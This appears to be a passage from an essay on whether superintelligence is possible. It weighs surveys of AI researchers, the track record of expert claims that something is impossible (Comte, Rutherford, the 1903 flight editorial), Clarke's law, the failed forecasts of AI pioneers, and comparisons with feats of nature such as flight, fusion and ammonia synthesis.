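Expecting humanity to refrain from building superintelligence can be optimistic, since it can mean believing that people will recognise a danger, resist large rewards and cooperate for a very long time. The expectation is much less flattering to humanity if it rests on a permanent ban that depends on a dictatorship's surveillance. *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the charge of general pessimism. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are more enthusiastic than most people about nuclear power and biotechnology. They think humanity can "hit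 the brakes" on AI, and that with much more time it could put itself in a good position to build superintelligence safely. They are pessimistic about what would happen if people built it with current methods.

People can support a ban without predicting that it will succeed. Campaigners usually want one because they fear that people will otherwise build a superintelligence, and Hardin's press release says leading experts think this could happen in less than ten years. Someone could support a ban as a precaution while thinking that superintelligence is unlikely to be built, but people don't campaign to ban things they think are impossible, such as perpetual motion machines. Anyone who thinks a ban is worth the trouble therefore accepts a reasonable possibility that people will build a superintelligence if nothing stops them.

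## What expert opinion and past claims of impossibility show

Few people can check every argument about minds, computing power and the limits of intelligence for themselves. Those who can't may want to know what experts think, and how often experts have been right when they called something impossible.

### What AI researchers expect

Most surveys ask when human-level AI will arrive, not whether superintelligence ever will, so the share of respondents who would answer "never" is often hard to find. Three surveys do report it.

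At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research, attendees said in a poll when they thought machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In 2012 and 2013, for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed attendees of specialist conferences, members of the Greek AI association and some of the most cited AI researchers. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick "never" for each probability. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned people who had worked on AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

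| Survey | Respondents | What the machine must do | Share answering "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 2006 | 123 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | Most jobs, as well as a typical person | 1.2% for a 10% chance, 4.1% for 50%, 16.5% for 90% |
| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | 3.9% |

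The questions were so different that the fall from 41% to 3.9% doesn't show that researchers changed their minds. The phrase "every aspect of human intelligence" may have made people at Dartmouth think of feelings and consciousness, which a superintelligence doesn't need.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents who answered "never" for a 90% chance of human-level AI meant only that they would never be that sure of it. The 1.2% figure matters more here, because it represents the two people who thought the chance would never reach even 10%. Everyone else thought it would reach at least 10% at some point, which most people would call a reasonable possibility. They assumed that science would continue without major disruption, which sets aside much of the doubt about the fourth premise, that people will not stop first.

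Müller and Bostrom also asked about something close to superintelligence: how likely machines would be to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of human-level machines existing. The median answer was 75%, though it was only 50% among the most cited researchers. In the 2022 round of its survey, AI Impacts set a stricter standard, machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years, and the median answer was 60%. Someone who gave human-level AI a 90% chance and this further step 60% would have to give superintelligence at least 54%.

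AI Impacts has run the largest series of these surveys, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, according to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. These respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding year was 2061 in the first round, 2059 in the second and 2047 in the third.

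Other respondents in the fourth round estimated that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2098. This is odd, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap. The exact years aren't very reliable, since a change of wording moved the date by 56 years, while eight years of progress in AI moved it by only 19.

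These surveys also can't show how many researchers would answer "never". In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers before combining them. The curve always reaches 100% given enough time, so the combined forecast treats everyone as expecting human-level AI eventually.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts from a panel that had about 340 experts when it began in 2025. The median forecast is an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The remaining 20% includes the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or arrives earlier but isn't recognised by panellists, as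 well as the chance that it never arrives.

That last possibility is easy to overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to correct its description of another result because it had presented a forecast of what panellists would say as a forecast of what would happen, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

In a survey for the March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging present methods, so their answers don't show that they thought AGI was impossible. In the Cybernews survey, about 54 of the 103 respondents said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, but only four said that it could never exist, so at least 50 thought a breakthrough was necessary without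 ruling out AGI.

### How much their opinion is worth

People who think human-level AI is impossible may not bother to answer a long questionnaire about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. In some of its questions, respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist, and he said not every researcher takes that for granted.

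The survey could undercount deniers if they were less likely to respond, but they are probably not a majority. If half of all researchers thought AGI impossible but only 4% of respondents said so, deniers would have to be 24 times less likely to respond than everyone else. If they were half as likely to respond, a true share of about 8% would appear as 4% in the survey.

The survey also has a bias in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because they publish less than they used to. In interviews with 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. Company staff know more about the newest systems but also have more to gain from believing in them.

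Training neural networks doesn't make someone an expert on whether superintelligence is possible. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about the future of AI depend mainly on assumptions about history and technology. The two sides disagree about, among other things, whether intelligence has to be biological and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. Fisher and Severini conclude that policymakers should take a wider view of who counts as an expert. That seems right for the first two premises, which concern minds and the limits of performance, but engineers' opinion should count for more on the third, that people could build the machine.

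Philosophers of mind have thought longer about the first premise. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran, 52% of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32% rejected it or leaned against it. In 2009 the figures were about 56% and 27%. But the 32% can't all be assumed to deny that superintelligence could be built. Chalmers rejects physicalism about consciousness and still defends the argument that machines will surpass people, while Landgrebe and Smith, who are strict materialists, reject that argument.

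Experts' recent forecasts about AI have been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of a collection of difficult programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. These results make it harder to dismiss the researchers' surveys as hype, but we can infer little about whether superintelligence is possible from forecasts that were too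 cautious about next year's test scores.

### The AI100 panel

The best-known denial by a group of AI experts appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, which a 17-person panel wrote in 2016 for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel said there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

Russell thought the panel was the first group of serious AI researchers to publicly call human-level or superhuman AI impossible, and he was surprised that it did so while the field was advancing so quickly. He suspected tribalism, and thought the panel was defending AI against perceived attacks with the strange argument that the field would never achieve its goals.

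The opinion wasn't new, since 50 people at Dartmouth had answered "never" ten years earlier. The panel may also have been making a weaker claim than Russell thought. Someone could doubt that a "race" of robots like those in films, with bodies and purposes of its own, is possible without doubting that a program could outthink people. The panel gave no reasons, so nobody can tell which premise it rejected. Its statement is therefore only the opinion of 17 people, who qualified it with "probably".

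### Stars, aeroplanes and atoms

Defenders of the argument for superintelligence often reply to such statements by listing things that experts once called impossible. In three of the usual examples, the experts had different reasons for saying so.

In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in his *Cours de philosophie positive* that astronomers might learn the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars, but could never study their chemical composition. He reasoned that people can examine a star only by looking at it. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element leaves its own pattern of lines in a spectrum, and Kirchhoff identified sodium in the sun from its light. Comte was right that people could only look, but he didn't know that a star's light can reveal what the star is made of.

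On 7 October 1903 an aeroplane that Samuel Langley had built with American government money fell into the Potomac River on launch. Two days later the *New York Times* published an editorial, "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". It suggested, based on how long evolution might need to give a bird wings, that mathematicians and mechanics might take "from one million to ten million years" to produce a working machine. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight 69 days after the editorial was published.

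The editorial was a joke about how long flight would take, though people often cite it as a claim that flight was impossible. The joke was based on the mistaken assumption that engineers would be slower than natural selection, whereas defenders of the argument from evolution assume the opposite.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times*. By his own later account, he was crossing a London street soon afterwards when he thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes an atom releases more than one new neutron. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

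Rutherford was right that firing particles at atoms one by one uses more energy than it yields, but he went on to dismiss atomic power in general. A critic of language models who concludes that nobody will ever build a superintelligence also generalizes from one method to all methods.

### Clarke's law and the denials that were right

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned such cases into a rule in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). According to his first law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, and one who says something is impossible is very probably wrong. Slate Star Codex's review of Russell's *Human Compatible* applies the law, half in jest, to Russell's view that superintelligence is possible, though at 58 Russell was not quite elderly.

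Clarke also distinguished failures of nerve, in which someone has the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead, from failures of imagination, in which an essential fact is still unknown and the person doesn't allow for it. Only the first kind is pessimism about what people can do with what they know. The editorial on flight fits it fairly well, because people already had gliders and petrol engines. The second kind fits Comte, who couldn't have known what Kirchhoff would find, and the 1933 claim, made before anyone had discovered nuclear fission.

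Taken literally, Clarke's law is hard to believe. Suppose someone thinks an invention has a 50% chance of being possible, and then hears a distinguished scientist call it impossible. She should conclude that it is 90% likely to be possible only if such scientists are nine times as likely to say this about a possible invention as about an impossible one. It is far more plausible that they say it about, for example, 90% of impossible inventions and 20% of possible ones, in which case her estimate should fall from 50% to about 18%.

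The famous mistakes show that the 20% isn't zero, but not how large it is, because the people who collect them leave out the denials that turned out to be right. If scientists had made a thousand such denials and been wrong about fifty, a writer could fill a chapter with the fifty.

Writers leave out one denial from 1775, when the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines or for squaring the circle. It was right that both were impossible. Like Comte and Rutherford, the Academy had no law of nature or proof on its side, since physicists established the conservation of energy only in the 1840s and Lindemann's proof that the circle can't be squared came in 1882. It relied on what was then known of mechanics and on a long series of failures. A denial can therefore be reasonable and correct before anyone has proved it.

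Anyone who argues that superintelligence is possible has to explain how AI differs from perpetual motion. The best answer is that inventors of perpetual motion machines never got closer to their goal. Nobody built a wheel that ran for a day without outside energy and then improved it to run for a week. In AI, chess programs went from losing to amateurs to beating the world champion, and other programs have improved similarly at translation and mathematics. This progress doesn't guarantee that superintelligence can be built, but one would expect to see it if superintelligence were possible, and not if it violated a law of nature.

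### Promises that AI's pioneers didn't keep

Optimistic predictions have also failed. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

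AI funding fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods researchers call AI winters. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) notes that these left the field with a reputation for overpromising, and that academics became wary of speculating about the future. That caution may help explain the AI100 panel's sentence better than tribalism does.

Predictions of runaway progress are older than computers. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining in the early 1900s. He concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

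Recent forecasts have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five predictions it has settled, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site, which names no author, deliberately records the loudest predictions, so its score is no more representative than a list of foolish denials. Todd's comparison covers a wider range of forecasters and suggests nearly the opposite.

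Almost all of these predictions failed on dates. Simon was wrong by thirty years about chess, but he was right that a computer could beat the world champion. It would have been a worse mistake to conclude in 1967 that no machine ever would. His forecast about all human work also missed its date, and it may or may not come true later. The pioneers' record does give us reason to distrust any expert who claims to know how much work remains.

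### Things that nature already does

Comparing superintelligence only with things that nature did first would avoid hand-picked lists. This rule excludes perpetual motion, which doesn't occur in nature, and includes flight, thought and nuclear fusion, which powers the sun. The comparison seems fairer because physics is already known to allow these things, so the only question is whether people can do them too.

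Human flight is a complete success. An airliner cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour, while a common swift reaches about 110 in level flight. Fusion is a partial success. People set off a fusion bomb in 1952, and in 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that they would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had delivered to the fuel (2.05 megajoules). But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no fusion power station exists yet.

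Bacteria have been reproducing for over three billion years, and biologists have long known that cells consist of ordinary chemicals. But nobody has yet built a cell from non-living ingredients that feeds, grows and divides for generation after generation as a bacterium does. In 2010 Craig Venter's team made a complete bacterial genome from laboratory chemicals, but they had to put it into an existing cell to get it to work. So nature doing something, even in the simplest organisms, doesn't mean that people will soon be able to do it.

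The cell may be a misleading comparison for thought, because the goal in building a cell is to copy the cell itself. When people want only what a natural process produces, they often find another way to get it. Soil bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures, which chemists still can't do on an industrial scale. But since 1913 factories have made ammonia at several hundred degrees and high pressure, and farmers now depend on it. A superintelligence would have to match what brains achieve without having to work the way they do, so building one is more like making ammonia than building a cell.

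Even if every attempt to match nature had succeeded, the second premise would still lack an existence proof. Aeroplanes are encouraging because they came to fly much faster than birds. But nobody had a serious reason to think that a bird's speed was the limit, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor have offered one for thinking that human ability is the limit in forecasting and persuasion.
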